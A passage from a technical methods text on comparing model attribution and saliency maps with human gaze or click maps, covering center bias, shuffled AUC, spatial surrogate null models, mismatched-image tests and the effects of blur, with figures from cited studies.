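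However, the formula removes only what resembles the chosen $C$. Gaze often spreads more widely from side to side than up and down, so a round Gaussian misses part of that pattern. If the pattern that the two maps share correlates only 0.8 with the chosen center map, about 0.07 of the spurious 0.18 remains after the correction.

The average human map is usually a better template than a Gaussian, provided it excludes the image being tested. But it also contains anything else the images have in common, such as faces in the upper half, and partial correlation will remove that along with the center bias.

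### Question-answering models

A center-only baseline is one fixed map, either a centered Gaussian or the average human map, that researchers score on every image as if it were a model. It takes almost no computation and shows how high a map can score without using the image.

Das and colleagues found that a synthetic center map, which uses neither the image nor the question, correlated with their human maps at 0.458, compared with about 0.25 for their question-answering models.

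They also tested a saliency model by Judd and colleagues, an older system that predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds. It was not given the questions, yet it scored 0.497, nearly twice as high as the models that were. Its maps correlated 0.877 with the center map, which suggests that most of its score came from center bias.

To remove the effect, Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with the center map and scored the models on the rest, which reversed the ranking. The saliency model fell from 0.497 to −0.063, while the best of the question-answering maps fell from 0.264 to 0.114. The other three kinds of question-answering map scored between 0.038 and 0.062.

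Dropping images is simple, but it increased the standard errors to between two and three times their former size. If the spread of scores stayed about the same, only between a fifth and a ninth of the human maps remained. Every remaining human map also has a zero or negative correlation with the center, so a map that favors the center scores lower on this subset even if it carries some information about the image. The question-answering models' small positive scores are therefore fairly good evidence of agreement beyond the center, but the saliency model's negative score is much weaker evidence that it had no such agreement.

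Partial correlation is gentler on the saliency model. With the averages for the full collection, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.497-0.877\times0.458}{\sqrt{(1-0.877^2)(1-0.458^2)}}\approx0.22$$

This estimate is approximate because the inputs are averages over many images. The best question-answering maps would beat 0.22 only if their correlation with the center were below about 0.15. With a correlation of 0.58, their score of 0.264 would fall to zero. Das and colleagues did not report that correlation, so the reversal may depend on their choice of correction.

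### Saliency models and gaze

Hayes and Henderson gave three saliency models a harder test, comparing each with its own center bias. The models, GBVS, Itti–Koch and AIM, compute their maps from low-level features such as color and edges. To estimate each model's bias, they averaged its maps of 459 photographs from another collection. The average keeps the model's bias toward certain positions and loses almost everything specific to a picture.

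They then measured how much of the variance in gaze each full map and each average map explained. Three groups of 65, 50 and 38 viewers, after exclusions, looked at each scene for 12 seconds to memorize it, judge how much they liked it, or search it for letters. The entries below are percentage points of variance explained, relative to the center-only map.

| Task | GBVS | Itti–Koch | AIM | Meaning maps (average) |
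|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | −8.1 | −25.5 | −33.2 | +9.7 |
| Judging | −13.3 | −25.8 | −32.5 | +10.3 |
| Searching | +4.8 | +6.8 | +5.3 | +10.0 |

In the first two tasks, every model predicted gaze worse than its own average map did. The models did slightly better than their average maps only in the search task, where people's center bias was weakest. The last column shows results for maps that Hayes and Henderson built from people's ratings of how informative or recognizable small patches of the scenes were. They multiplied these maps by each model's center bias, so the gains show what the ratings add to that bias.

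Hayes and Henderson concluded that theories of gaze based on low-level features generalize poorly to real scenes. Comparison with a center-only baseline is somewhat harsh, though, because a map can score below the baseline and still contain real information about gaze. Suppose a model's map is the sum of two equally strong, uncorrelated parts: a center map that correlates 0.6 with gaze and an image-specific part that correlates 0.2. The whole map scores (0.6 + 0.2)/√2 = 0.57, which is below 0.6 because the weaker image-specific part gets as much weight as the center map. That part is still informative, since the whole map's partial correlation with gaze, controlling for the center map, is 0.25.

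AIM's center bias is weak, so it contributes little to AIM's full maps. But correlation ignores contrast, so when that bias is used alone as the baseline, it scores as high as a stronger bias of the same shape would. This helps explain why AIM, the least center-biased model, came out furthest behind the baseline.

### Object localization

Researchers in object localization have used a center-only baseline in a similar way. The task is to locate objects using a network trained only on labels for what each picture contains, not where it is. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, tested class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and five later methods. They thresholded each map, drew a box around the largest remaining region and counted the box as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn box was at least 0.5. They used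 the best-performing threshold for each method and dataset. With the same procedure, a centered Gaussian always produces a box in the middle of the image, and the threshold sets the box to the size that works best for the dataset.

In *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022) recomputed the baseline and added iNatLoc500, a new collection of animal photographs. They took the CAM scores for the three older datasets from an updated version of the first evaluation.

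| Dataset | Center (Choe and colleagues) | CAM (Choe and colleagues) | Center (Cole and colleagues) | CAM (Cole and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.5 | 63.5 | 53.4 | 63.7 |
| CUB (birds) | 59.7 | 68.8 | 56.8 | 63.0 |
| OpenImages | 45.8 | 59.1 | 46.0 | 58.5 |
| iNatLoc500 | – | – | 42.8 | 60.2 |

The box scores in the two halves of the table are not directly comparable, because those in the second half average over three IoU thresholds (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). The CAM scores in the first half are also averages over three networks, while the second half uses one. For OpenImages, which has outlines instead of boxes, both teams used the same pixel-based measure, and their center baselines differ by only 0.2.

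A centered box finds the object in about half of ImageNet's pictures. CAM scores 63.5, a real gain of about ten points, but much smaller than the score alone suggests. The bird photographs are a worse test, since networks that Choe and colleagues trained on them with randomly chosen settings did worse than the center map 66 percent of the time. On iNatLoc500, where centered boxes work less well, CAM's lead grows to 17 points. The choice of pictures can matter more than the choice of method, since none of the five later methods beat CAM by more than 0.2 points on average in the first evaluation.

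ImageNet also supplied the pictures for ClickMe, so the average ClickMe map is an obvious control for the results that use that game.

### Recent gaze comparisons

Center-only baselines are still not standard. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) combined attention weights and gradients into a single map for a model's whole written answer, and compared the maps of a Qwen vision-language model with the human maps of Das and colleagues. The rank correlation was 0.250, the highest among six attribution methods. Shen contrasted this with −0.20 from earlier work and argued that large vision-language models are not intrinsically misaligned with people.

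Shen compared GLIMPSE only with other attribution methods, not with a center-only map. The center map of Das and colleagues had scored 0.458 on this collection. That is not the exact baseline for Shen's subset, which included only open-ended questions with at least three human maps each, and Shen averaged those maps. But averaging removes noise and should, if anything, raise a center map's score. The center map would have to score far lower on the subset than on the full validation set to fall below 0.250. Shen's result shows that GLIMPSE matches human maps better than the other attribution methods do, but not whether it matches them better than a center map does.

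In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) recorded the gaze of ten people on 33 scenes and had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, list the points where viewers would look. GPT-4o's blurred maps had an average AUC of 0.806, an NSS of 0.99 and a Pearson correlation of 0.52. Wang and Vallejo compared these scores only with chance levels, such as 0.5 for AUC. On a different set of photographs, Jia and Bruce's center map had an AUC of 0.802, an NSS of 0.97 and a Pearson correlation of 0.40. The similar AUC and NSS scores may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different images and defined fixated pixels differently, but they are still a good reason to compute a center-only score for the 33 scenes.

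Wang and Vallejo's prompt told the model to "apply mild centre bias", and the three other models in the study received the same prompt. Some of the center bias in these maps may come from the models following this instruction.

Other recent studies do include the center baseline. In Christian and colleagues' study, the average gaze map came close to the human ceiling on one task. All four of their captioning models predicted fixations beyond what a center map could. The captioning models resembled GBVS more than any other saliency model, but GBVS maps correlated 0.93 with the center map, so the resemblance may reflect only a shared center bias.

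*Human versus Computer Vision* scores a center map alongside its models and corrects for center bias by drawing its comparison points from gaze on other images. With this correction, every model scored slightly higher than the center map, deep networks by 0.033 to 0.041 and classical detectors by 0.011 to 0.020.

Center bias also affects comparisons of fixation order. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) reports that on Gaze-CIFAR-10, a set of small object pictures with gaze recordings, a fixation sequence that stays in the middle of the image scores high on common measures. It proposes a replacement measure that places each model on a scale defined by human, center and corner sequences.

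### When position hides agreement

Position can also lower a score. If model and human maps concentrate in different places overall, that difference can hide a shared response to changes in content.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues give a clear example in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (September 2026), although it concerns positions in a sequence, not in an image. They used puzzles in which seven symbols follow one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, and the solver supplies the eighth symbol. They recorded how long people looked at each of the seven positions, and measured how much attention certain heads in 17 language models gave to each one. Both sets of results form a grid of 8 patterns by 7 positions.

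Pinier and colleagues looked at "novelty" heads, which attend mostly to a symbol that occurs only once, and "repetition" heads, which attend mostly to symbols that recur. The raw correlations with human gaze were slightly negative, at −0.051 for novelty heads and −0.094 for repetition heads. They then subtracted each position's average over the eight patterns, separately for the models and for people. The correlations became 0.373 for novelty heads and −0.285 for repetition heads, with the same signs in all 17 models.

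To see how this can happen, write $P_{ki}$ and $Q_{ki}$ for the two values at position $i$ in pattern $k$, and $\bar P_i$ and $\bar Q_i$ for the averages over patterns. The covariance over the whole grid has two parts:

$$\mathrm{cov}(P,Q)=\mathrm{cov}_i(\bar P_i,\bar Q_i)+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{cov}_k(P_{ki},Q_{ki})$$

Here $m$ is the number of positions. The first part compares overall preferences for position, and the second compares how attention at each position changes from one pattern to the next. For the novelty heads, the first part was negative and masked a positive second part. Pinier and colleagues used rank correlations, for which the split holds only roughly.

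The same subtraction works for images, with the model's average map subtracted from each of its maps and the average human map from each human map. Unlike partial correlation with one template, this allows the model and people to have different position biases. It needs enough images to estimate both averages well, and it changes what the score measures. The score of 0.373 after subtraction means that attention shifts in similar ways from pattern to pattern, while the raw score of −0.051 means that the heads and people do not favor the same positions overall. Both scores are worth reporting, but Pinier and colleagues gave the raw values only in an appendix.

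The higher score also doesn't mean that the models relied on the novelty heads. The agreement came mostly from the five patterns in which the symbol that occurs once is also the correct answer, and removing novelty heads harmed performance less, on average, than removing randomly chosen heads.

### Shuffled and farthest-neighbor AUC

For gaze data, researchers can correct for center bias by changing which points count as misses. In ordinary AUC, most of those points are far from the middle, so a map that highlights the center scores well. Shuffled AUC instead uses points that people fixated on other images. These are just as central as the fixations on the image being scored, so a map that stays the same for every image averages about 0.5 over a collection, whatever its shape. The equivalent for whole maps is the mismatched-image null, which compares a map for one image with a map for another.

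Jia and Bruce scored a center map and a range of saliency models both ways on one set of photographs. They also proposed a variant called farthest-neighbor AUC, which appears in the last column.

| Map | Pearson | AUC | Shuffled AUC | Farthest-neighbor AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center map | 0.397 | 0.802 | 0.515 | 0.607 |
| Itti | 0.270 | 0.693 | 0.638 | 0.701 |
| GBVS | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.636 | 0.747 |
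| AWS | 0.466 | 0.787 | 0.707 | 0.789 |
| Neural network | 0.694 | 0.856 | 0.717 | 0.817 |

The center map does better than the Itti model on the first two scores and worse on the last two. GBVS, which is strongly center-biased, falls behind AWS.

A serious side effect of shuffled AUC is that it can reward maps for avoiding the middle. Suppose a picture has left, middle and right regions that receive 40, 50 and 10 percent of fixations, while the shares on other pictures are 20, 60 and 20 percent. A perfect map of gaze ranks the middle first, then the left, then the right, but its shuffled AUC is 0.48, slightly below chance. A map that swaps the left and middle scores 0.62, although more fixations fell in the middle. Under ordinary AUC with regions of equal size, the perfect map scores higher, at 0.63 against 0.60.

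In general, shuffled AUC is highest for a map of the ratio of gaze on this image to gaze on other images. In the example, that ratio is 2 on the left, 0.83 in the middle and 0.5 on the right. A model that correctly predicts central gaze is therefore at a disadvantage against one that divides out the center bias.

Farthest-neighbor AUC reduces this penalty. For each image, Jia and Bruce compared its fixation map with those of all the other images, picked the five least similar and drew the comparison points from them. These points still tend to fall where people look in general, but they overlap less with the fixations on the image itself. If the least similar images in the example had 10 percent of their fixations on the left, 20 in the middle and 70 on the right, the perfect map would score 0.785 and the altered one 0.815, so the altered map would still score higher, but by much less. Jia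 and Bruce also show maps that are high near the edge of a picture although people looked at the middle. One of these maps has a shuffled AUC of 0.540 and a farthest-neighbor AUC of 0.379.

The drawback is a less convenient scale. The center map, which ignores the image, scores 0.607 instead of 0.5, so the center-only baseline is still necessary. The score also depends on how many neighbors the researcher uses, and with all the other images as neighbors, it becomes the same as shuffled AUC. Information gain avoids the choice of comparison points by directly measuring the improvement over a center map.

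### When the object really is in the middle

All of these corrections can remove true agreement. For example, in a collection where every photograph shows a dog in the middle, a classifier might rely on the dog and people might click on it. Their maps would agree because both depend on the dog, but partial correlation would remove most of the agreement, shuffled AUC would fall to about 0.5, and dropping center-biased human maps would leave no images. A corrected score near zero therefore means only that the data contain no evidence of agreement beyond the center, and the model and people may still rely on the same things.

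The uncorrected score also can't show whether a network's maps are high in the middle because of the object or because of its position. A network whose maps were high there only because of its padding could score just as well on these photographs. When the object is always in the center, no statistic can separate the two explanations, so the researcher needs photographs with the object elsewhere.

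One option is to use a collection with more off-center objects, as Cole and colleagues' results for iNatLoc500 suggest. Another is to move the object. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* does this for recognition, using synthetic images to isolate the effect of an object's position on a model's performance. For attribution maps, a researcher could crop each photograph so that the dog ends up near a corner, then compute the model's map again. The earlier agreement was due to the dog if the high region moves with it, and due to position if the region stays in the middle. Human maps from clicks can be cropped along with the picture, as long as people clicked on the object because of what it was and not where it was. Gaze has to be recorded again on the cropped pictures, because viewers may still look at the middle first.

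## Choosing what counts as chance agreement

Smoothness widens the range of scores that unrelated maps get, and a shared center raises their average. A significance test accounts for these effects only if its version of chance includes them. Researchers usually simulate chance: they replace one of the two maps with a random one, recompute the similarity score, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The resulting scores form a null distribution. If $b$ of $B$ random maps score at least as high as the real map, then

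$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

Adding 1 to each count includes the real score among the possible results, so $p$ is never zero.

The choice of random maps matters because anything that the real maps share and the random maps lack can make a score significant.

| Null | Source of the random map | Smoothness | Center bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffle | The same pixels in random order | Lost | Lost |
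| Wraparound shift | The whole map, moved | Kept, except along a seam | Lost |
| Permute-smooth-rescale, BrainSMASH | Shuffled pixels, smoothed to match the original | Roughly kept | Lost |
| Fourier, wavelet or eigenmode surrogate | The map's component waves, scrambled | Kept, or nearly so | Lost |
| Mismatched image | A real map of another image | Kept | Kept |

### Shuffled pixels

Shuffling the pixels gives the same false positives as the ordinary test, even though it seems free of assumptions. It keeps the pixel values but discards their positions, so the correlations it produces spread no more widely than those of independent observations.

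Deblauwe, Kennel and Couteron (2012), in *Testing Pairwise Association between Spatially Autocorrelated Variables*, counted false positives among 1,000 pairs of unrelated simulated images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Even when autocorrelation was fairly low, more than 36 percent of the pairs were significant at the 5 percent level in a shuffling test. In NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a 2026 benchmark from a software package for comparing brain maps, the false positive rate was 60 to 70 percent for maps about as smooth as real ones. Using 400 brain regions instead of 70 did not help, because the maps had only about 10 effective degrees of freedom either way.

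### Shifting or scrambling a map

A spatial surrogate is a random map that keeps the smoothness of the original but breaks its link to the other map. The simplest way to make one is to shift the whole map a random distance horizontally and vertically, wrapping whatever leaves one edge around to the opposite edge. Every peak keeps its height and shape unless an edge cuts it in two. The map can also be rotated by quarter turns or mirrored to produce more variants.

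Wraparound puts pixels from opposite edges of the map next to each other, and the jump between them makes the surrogate less smooth than the original. Deblauwe and colleagues found that shifts worked well at low autocorrelation but gave clearly too many false positives when the autocorrelation extended well beyond the size of the image.

A smooth map also has few shifts that differ much from one another. A 224 by 224 map has 50,176 possible shifts, but moving a map with a blur width of 20 pixels by two or three pixels hardly changes it. For two such maps, all the shifts are equivalent to only about ten independent ones, so a p-value of 0.001 from this test means little.

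Fourier surrogates split the map into waves, keep each wave's strength and randomize its position. They treat the image as a pattern that repeats in every direction, so opposite edges meet, as they do with shifts, and the two methods failed at about the same point.

Deblauwe and colleagues therefore proposed surrogates based on wavelets, which are short, localized waves. Their method starts from random noise and adjusts its energy at each scale, and in each of six directions, to match the original map. On continuous-valued maps, these surrogates kept the false-positive rate close to nominal at every degree of autocorrelation tested. On real maps of terrain and plant growth, ignoring direction doubled the false-positive rate. Gaze maps spread sideways, so they probably need the directional version.

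Wavelet surrogates did worse on maps that contained only zeros and ones, with about 13 percent false positives at the highest autocorrelation. For an overlap score such as IoU, it is probably safer to make surrogates of the original continuous map and then threshold each one the same way as the real map.

### Permute, smooth and rescale

Viladomat, Mazumder and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Significance of Global and Local Correlations under Spatial Autocorrelation*, start by shuffling the pixels and then put the smoothness back. They measure smoothness with a variogram, which gives, for each distance, half the average squared difference between pixels that far apart. In a smooth map, the variogram is low at short distances and rises with distance. The method has five steps:

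1. Compute the variogram of the original map.
2. Shuffle the pixels.
3. Smooth the shuffled map by several different amounts $\delta$, and compute the variogram of each result $X_\delta$.
4. For each amount, find the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that bring $\alpha+\beta\,\gamma_\delta$ closest to the original variogram, where $\gamma_\delta$ is the variogram of $X_\delta$. Keep the amount that fits best.
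5. Compute the surrogate, with $Z$ for independent random noise of variance 1:

$$\hat X=|\beta|^{1/2}X_\delta+|\alpha|^{1/2}Z$$

The first term restores the contrast that smoothing removed, and the second adds back any pixel-to-pixel noise in the original. Only one of the two maps needs surrogates, since randomizing one is enough to remove any real relationship between them.

Viladomat and colleagues used the method to test the correlation between number of species and remoteness across more than 19,000 places in the tropical forests of the Americas. The correlation was 0.224. The standard test gave a p-value of effectively zero, while the test with 1,000 surrogates gave 0.057.

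In simulations with strong autocorrelation, the surrogates produced 5 percent false positives, compared with about 9 percent for the 1989 test based on an effective sample size. With weak autocorrelation on a fine grid, the surrogates produced slightly more false positives than the 1989 test, 7.5 percent against 5.5. Strong autocorrelation left so little information in the data that even a test using the true null distribution detected a correlation of 0.2 only about 10 percent of the time. Increasing the grid from 441 points to 10,201 made no difference.

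### Surrogates from brain imaging

Brain researchers face much the same problem when they compare, say, a map of gene activity with one of cortical thickness. A popular tool, BrainSMASH (Brain Surrogate Maps with Autocorrelated Spatial Heterogeneity), also shuffles a map and then smooths and rescales it to match the original map's variogram.

The spin test is closer to a shift. The cortex is a folded sheet, and software can inflate each hemisphere into a sphere. The researcher rotates the sphere by a random angle, gives each location the value that landed nearest to it, and returns the result to the folded surface. A sphere has no edges, so the rotation creates no seam. But each hemisphere has an area without cortical data, called the medial wall, and rotation moves this blank area onto the cortex.

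In *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025) simulated maps directly on a sphere and found that the spin test gave 5 percent false positives at every level of smoothness. When they simulated maps on the folded cortex instead, the rate rose with smoothness, because inflating the cortex stretches some distances more than others. Discarding the 77.5 percent of rotations that distorted distances most brought the rate back to 5 percent. Discarding more made the test too strict, possibly because the remaining rotations left the map too similar to the original.

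Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, avoid the sphere's distortions and the hole by working with geometric eigenmodes. These are the standing-wave patterns that fit a particular surface, ordered from coarse to fine. Their method, eigenstrapping, has four steps:

1. Write the map as a weighted sum of eigenmodes.
2. Sort the modes into groups of similar wavelength, with three modes in the coarsest group, five in the next, then seven, and so on.
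3. Within each group, replace the modes with random mixtures of one another, using a random rotation matrix. Scaling the modes beforehand, and undoing it afterward, allows for the small differences in wavelength within a group.
4. Add the mixed modes up with the original weights.

Each group contributes about as much to the surrogate as it did to the original, so the smoothness stays the same while the high and low points move. The surrogate's values are roughly Gaussian, and an optional last step replaces them with the original map's values, matched by rank.

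On a flat rectangular image of width $W$ and height $H$, the equivalent modes are products of cosines, $\cos(\pi px/W)\cos(\pi qy/H)$ for whole numbers $p$ and $q$. The same four steps would work there without a seam, because the image doesn't wrap around.

Koussis and colleagues compared the three methods on pairs of unrelated maps, using 1,000 pairs at each of seven smoothness levels from 0 (pure noise) to 3 (very smooth). The table gives the percentage of false positives at a nominal 5 percent significance level.

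| Method | Smoothness 2 | Smoothness 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenmode rotation | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Spin test | 7.4 | 12.3 |
| BrainSMASH | 29.2 | 36.3 |

Eigenmode rotation stayed between 2.1 and 5.6 percent across all seven levels. That result depended on matching the number of modes to the smoothness of the maps, from up to 2,500 modes for noise down to three to eight for the smoothest maps. BrainSMASH did badly because its surrogates were not smooth enough over long distances, which made the null distribution too narrow.

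These rates fit an earlier comparison of null models by Markello and Misic (2021), which Koussis and colleagues cite as finding that both the spin test and BrainSMASH gave false positive rates of 10 to 50 percent on very smooth maps, where 5 percent was expected. In NiSpace's benchmark, every method tested also gave too many false positives on very smooth maps. There were also too many on maps of pure noise, for which surrogates designed to be smooth are unsuitable.

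The choice of surrogate can determine whether a result is significant. Koussis and colleagues correlated the main pattern of gene activity in the cortex with a map derived from studies of cognition. The correlation's p-value was 0.008 with BrainSMASH, 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with eigenmode rotation.

### Why moving the center creates false agreement

All of these surrogates rest on the assumption that the map is stationary, with peaks equally likely anywhere. A map with center bias is not stationary, and its surrogates move the central peak elsewhere, so they remove the center bias along with any real agreement.

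For wraparound shifts, this follows from a line of algebra. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two maps with their means subtracted, and let $x_{i+s}$ be the value that shift $s$ brings to pixel $i$. Summing over all shifts gives

$$\sum_s\sum_i x_{i+s}\,y_i=\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i y_i\Big)=0$$

The null distribution therefore has an average of exactly zero, however strongly both maps are concentrated in the middle. In an extreme case, a model and a group of people might both produce the same centered Gaussian for every image. The correlation is 1, and every shift lowers it. The unshifted position has the highest correlation of the 50,176 possible positions, so $p$ is about 0.00002 even though neither map depends on the image.

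Weaker center bias has the same effect once there are enough images. Suppose that a shared center gives otherwise unrelated maps an average correlation of 0.18. If the standard deviation for one image is about 0.22, as it is at a blur width of 20 pixels, the correlation for a single image will usually not be significant. Over 100 images, the standard deviation of the mean falls to 0.022. The average is then about eight standard deviations above zero, so the test result will indicate "agreement" nearly every time.

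Subtracting the two average maps before making surrogates partly solves the problem. It removes the shared peak, but the remaining values may still vary more in the middle than near the edges, and stationary surrogates don't reproduce that pattern either.

### Maps from other images

The mismatched-image null pairs real maps of different images. Both maps therefore have realistic smoothness, center bias and skewed values, and the pair lacks only a common image.

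With $K$ images, let $s_{kl}$ be the score between the model's map for image $k$ and the human map for image $l$. These scores fill a $K$ by $K$ table, with the matched pairs on the diagonal. To test the average matched score, the researcher randomly reassigns the human maps to the images, averages the $K$ scores for the new pairs, and repeats this a few thousand times. Each reassignment picks $K$ cells from the same table, so each score needs to be computed only once.

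For Pearson correlation, a researcher can find the average of the whole table without computing each cell, by multiplying the average rescaled model map by the average rescaled human map pixel by pixel and averaging the products. With 1,000 images, this requires two average maps instead of a million correlations. The result includes the matched pairs, but they are only one cell in $K$, and a researcher with few images can take them out.

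The mismatched scores are not independent, because each map appears in many of them. A t test that treats all $K(K-1)$ scores as independent observations would exaggerate the evidence. The number of images also limits how small the p-value can be. Five images allow only 120 assignments, so $p$ cannot fall below about 0.008, while ten allow more than three million.

Researchers must also decide which images can fairly exchange maps. Portrait and landscape photographs have differently shaped maps, so researchers should exchange maps only within each format. Frames from the same video and near-duplicate images will raise the mismatched scores because they share content. If a collection contains both dogs and cars, exchanging maps across the whole collection tests for any agreement that depends on the image, including the usual position of a dog's face, while exchanging maps only among dogs tests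 for agreement about the particular photograph.

### Chance agreement in ClickMe

In the ClickMe data, even mismatched maps, which come from different images, are positively correlated on average. Linsley and colleagues picked two random players for each of 10,000 images, blurred their maps and computed the rank correlation, which averaged 0.58. When the two maps came from different images, the average over 10,000 pairings was 0.18.

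If the pattern common to all ClickMe maps accounts for this 0.18, each player's map correlates about 0.42 with that pattern. The formula for partial correlation then gives

$$\frac{0.58-0.18}{1-0.18}\approx0.49$$

Two players' agreement about a specific picture is therefore closer to 0.49 than to 0.58. The calculation is approximate because it uses averages over many pairs.

Linsley and colleagues divided each network's score by 0.58, so that 100 percent meant agreeing with a player as well as another player does. Zero on this scale is below chance, because human maps of the wrong image score 0.18/0.58, or 31 percent. The last column below starts the scale at 0.18 instead.

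| Network | Published score | Rank correlation | Percent of the way from 0.18 to 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ClickMe maps | 31.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.61 | 0.25 | 18 |
| GALA-ResNet-50 | 64.21 | 0.37 | 48 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 64.36 | 0.37 | 48 |
| GALA-ResNet-50 trained on ClickMe boxes | 76.42 | 0.44 | 66 |
| GALA-ResNet-50 trained on ClickMe maps | 88.56 | 0.51 | 83 |

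ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier, and SE and GALA are attention modules added to it. The boxes are rectangles drawn around the area that players painted. On the published scale, the best network scores about twice as high as the plain ResNet-50. Subtracting 0.18 from both scores raises that ratio to more than four.

However, 0.18 is the chance level for two people, and a network's chance level can be quite different. On mismatched images, a network's average score is 0.42 times the correlation between its maps and the average human map. If that correlation is 0.8, the network scores 0.34 by chance, which is 59 percent on the published scale. If it is 0.1, the network scores 0.04, or 7 percent. Networks trained on ClickMe maps could have learned the average human map, so their chance levels may be especially high. Measuring a network's chance level requires comparing its maps with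 human maps of other images, and Linsley and colleagues do not report this comparison.

Their p-values have the same problem. For each network, they used the proportion of images that scored below 0.18 as the p-value. This proportion is a reasonable measure of how consistently a network exceeds 0.18, but not of how likely the network's average score would be by chance. A network with a chance level of 0.34 could exceed 0.18 on almost every image without responding to what the image shows. The plain ResNet-50 was not significant by this measure, but it may still have scored reliably above its own chance level.

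The ClickMe figures also give an estimate of how a center-only baseline would score. For any collection of human maps, the average correlation between the individual maps and their average is the square root of the average mismatched correlation. Here that is $\sqrt{0.18}$ = 0.42, or 73 percent on the published scale. One fixed map would therefore score higher than both attention networks that had no ClickMe training. It scores higher than a mismatched player's map because averaging removes features specific to individual players and pictures. A network that scores below 73 percent can still respond to the image as people do, as long as it exceeds its own mismatched score.

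### Pixels, images, people and models

A significance test also depends on which parts of the study would be new if someone repeated it. A test based on pixels or spatial surrogates applies only to the pair of maps tested. Reassigning maps among images extends the conclusion to similar images, but not to other people or models.

Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) had to choose what counts as chance agreement in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*. Twenty-five people classified 60 photographs of objects, rooms and landscapes in three ways: normally, while deliberately looking at the most relevant areas, and with the added task of outlining the relevant area. Müller and colleagues compared the resulting human maps with Grad-CAM maps from one network. The outlines matched the network's maps best for photographs of objects, but all three kinds of human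 map matched about equally poorly for landscapes.

Müller and colleagues treated the 60 images, rather than the 25 people, as the observations. They explain that they had to do this because they had added up everyone's fixations and drawings before making the maps, so there was no separate score for each person. They also saw an advantage in this, because the analysis could include differences between individual images instead of averaging over them.

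The drawback is that the tests ignore differences between people, so the p-values do not reflect how the maps might change with a new group of 25. People who made more or longer fixations also had more influence on the gaze maps, although giving everyone equal weight made no notable difference. The conclusions about image types are limited too, because each type contained only two categories. The 20 landscapes, for example, were all deserts or wheat fields, so they may represent landscapes in general less well than 20 different kinds of scene would.

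To generalize to new images and new people at once, a researcher can use a model with crossed random effects. "Crossed" means that every person sees every image. Let $y_{jk}$ be the similarity between the model's map and person $j$'s map for image $k$:

$$y_{jk}=\mu+u_k+v_j+e_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $u_k$ is how much higher or lower image $k$ scores, $v_j$ is the same for person $j$, and $e_{jk}$ is whatever remains. With $K$ images and $J$ people, the variance of the average score is

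$$\mathrm{var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{JK}$$

Suppose that a study of the same size has standard deviations of 0.15 between images, 0.10 between people and 0.20 for the remainder. The standard error then depends heavily on the unit of analysis:

| Treated as independent observations | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|
| 1,500 individual scores | 0.007 |
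| 60 image averages | 0.020 |
| 25 person averages | 0.021 |
| Images and people, crossed | 0.028 |

Treating all 1,500 scores as independent makes the standard error four times too small. Adding images lowers the standard error, but with 25 people it cannot fall below 0.10/√25 = 0.02.

To account for center bias, $y_{jk}$ can be the matched score minus the average score between the same person's map and the model's maps of other images. Its average $\mu$ is then zero if the model and people agree only because of biases they share across images.

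The crossed model needs a usable map from each person for each image. When people make only a few fixations, a researcher can instead repeatedly resample people and images with replacement, rebuild the pooled human maps and recompute the average score. The spread of the resulting scores reflects uncertainty from both people and images. The mean of these scores tends to be slightly too low, because a resampled group contains duplicate people, which makes its pooled maps noisier.

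Claims about a kind of model should rest on several models of that kind. Linsley and colleagues found that ClickMe training raised GALA's score from 64.21 to 88.56, with p < 0.001 in a randomization test on the differences for individual images. That test shows that the difference between these two trained networks would hold on similar images, but it does not measure how much the scores would vary if each network were retrained from a new random start. Accounting for that variation requires treating each training run as one observation. Ten fine-tuned versions of one network are much closer to one observation than to ten, so a comparison between architectures needs independently trained examples of each.

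## Smoothing and resolution: how blur raises or lowers a score

Researchers blur maps before comparing them because pixel-to-pixel noise can hide real agreement and make the score too low. But too much blur can make the score too high, because it gives more weight to broad patterns that the maps of every image share, such as center bias. Blur also lowers the effective sample size, so unrelated maps get more extreme scores by chance.

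### Averaging out noise

Suppose that a model's map $P$ is the sum of a signal $S$ and noise that is unrelated to both the signal and the human map $Q$. The noise adds to the variance of $P$ but not to its covariance with $Q$, so

$$r_{PQ}=\frac{r_{SQ}}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the noise divided by that of the signal. If the true correlation $r_{SQ}$ is 0.6 and the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, the observed correlation is 0.6/√10 ≈ 0.19. Averaging 25 pixels with independent noise divides the noise variance by 25, and the correlation rises to 0.6/√(1 + 9/25) ≈ 0.51.

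A Gaussian blur reduces pixel noise about as much as averaging $4\pi\sigma^2$ values, if σ is at least about one pixel. A σ of 1.4 pixels is therefore enough to raise the correlation from 0.19 to 0.51. Noise in the human map lowers the correlation in the same way, and blurring that map or adding more people reduces that noise.

The calculation assumes that the blur leaves the signal intact, which is true only if the signal changes little over the width of the blur. A Gaussian hill of width $\ell$ keeps this share of its variance after a blur of width σ:

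$$\frac{\ell^2}{\ell^2+\sigma^2}$$

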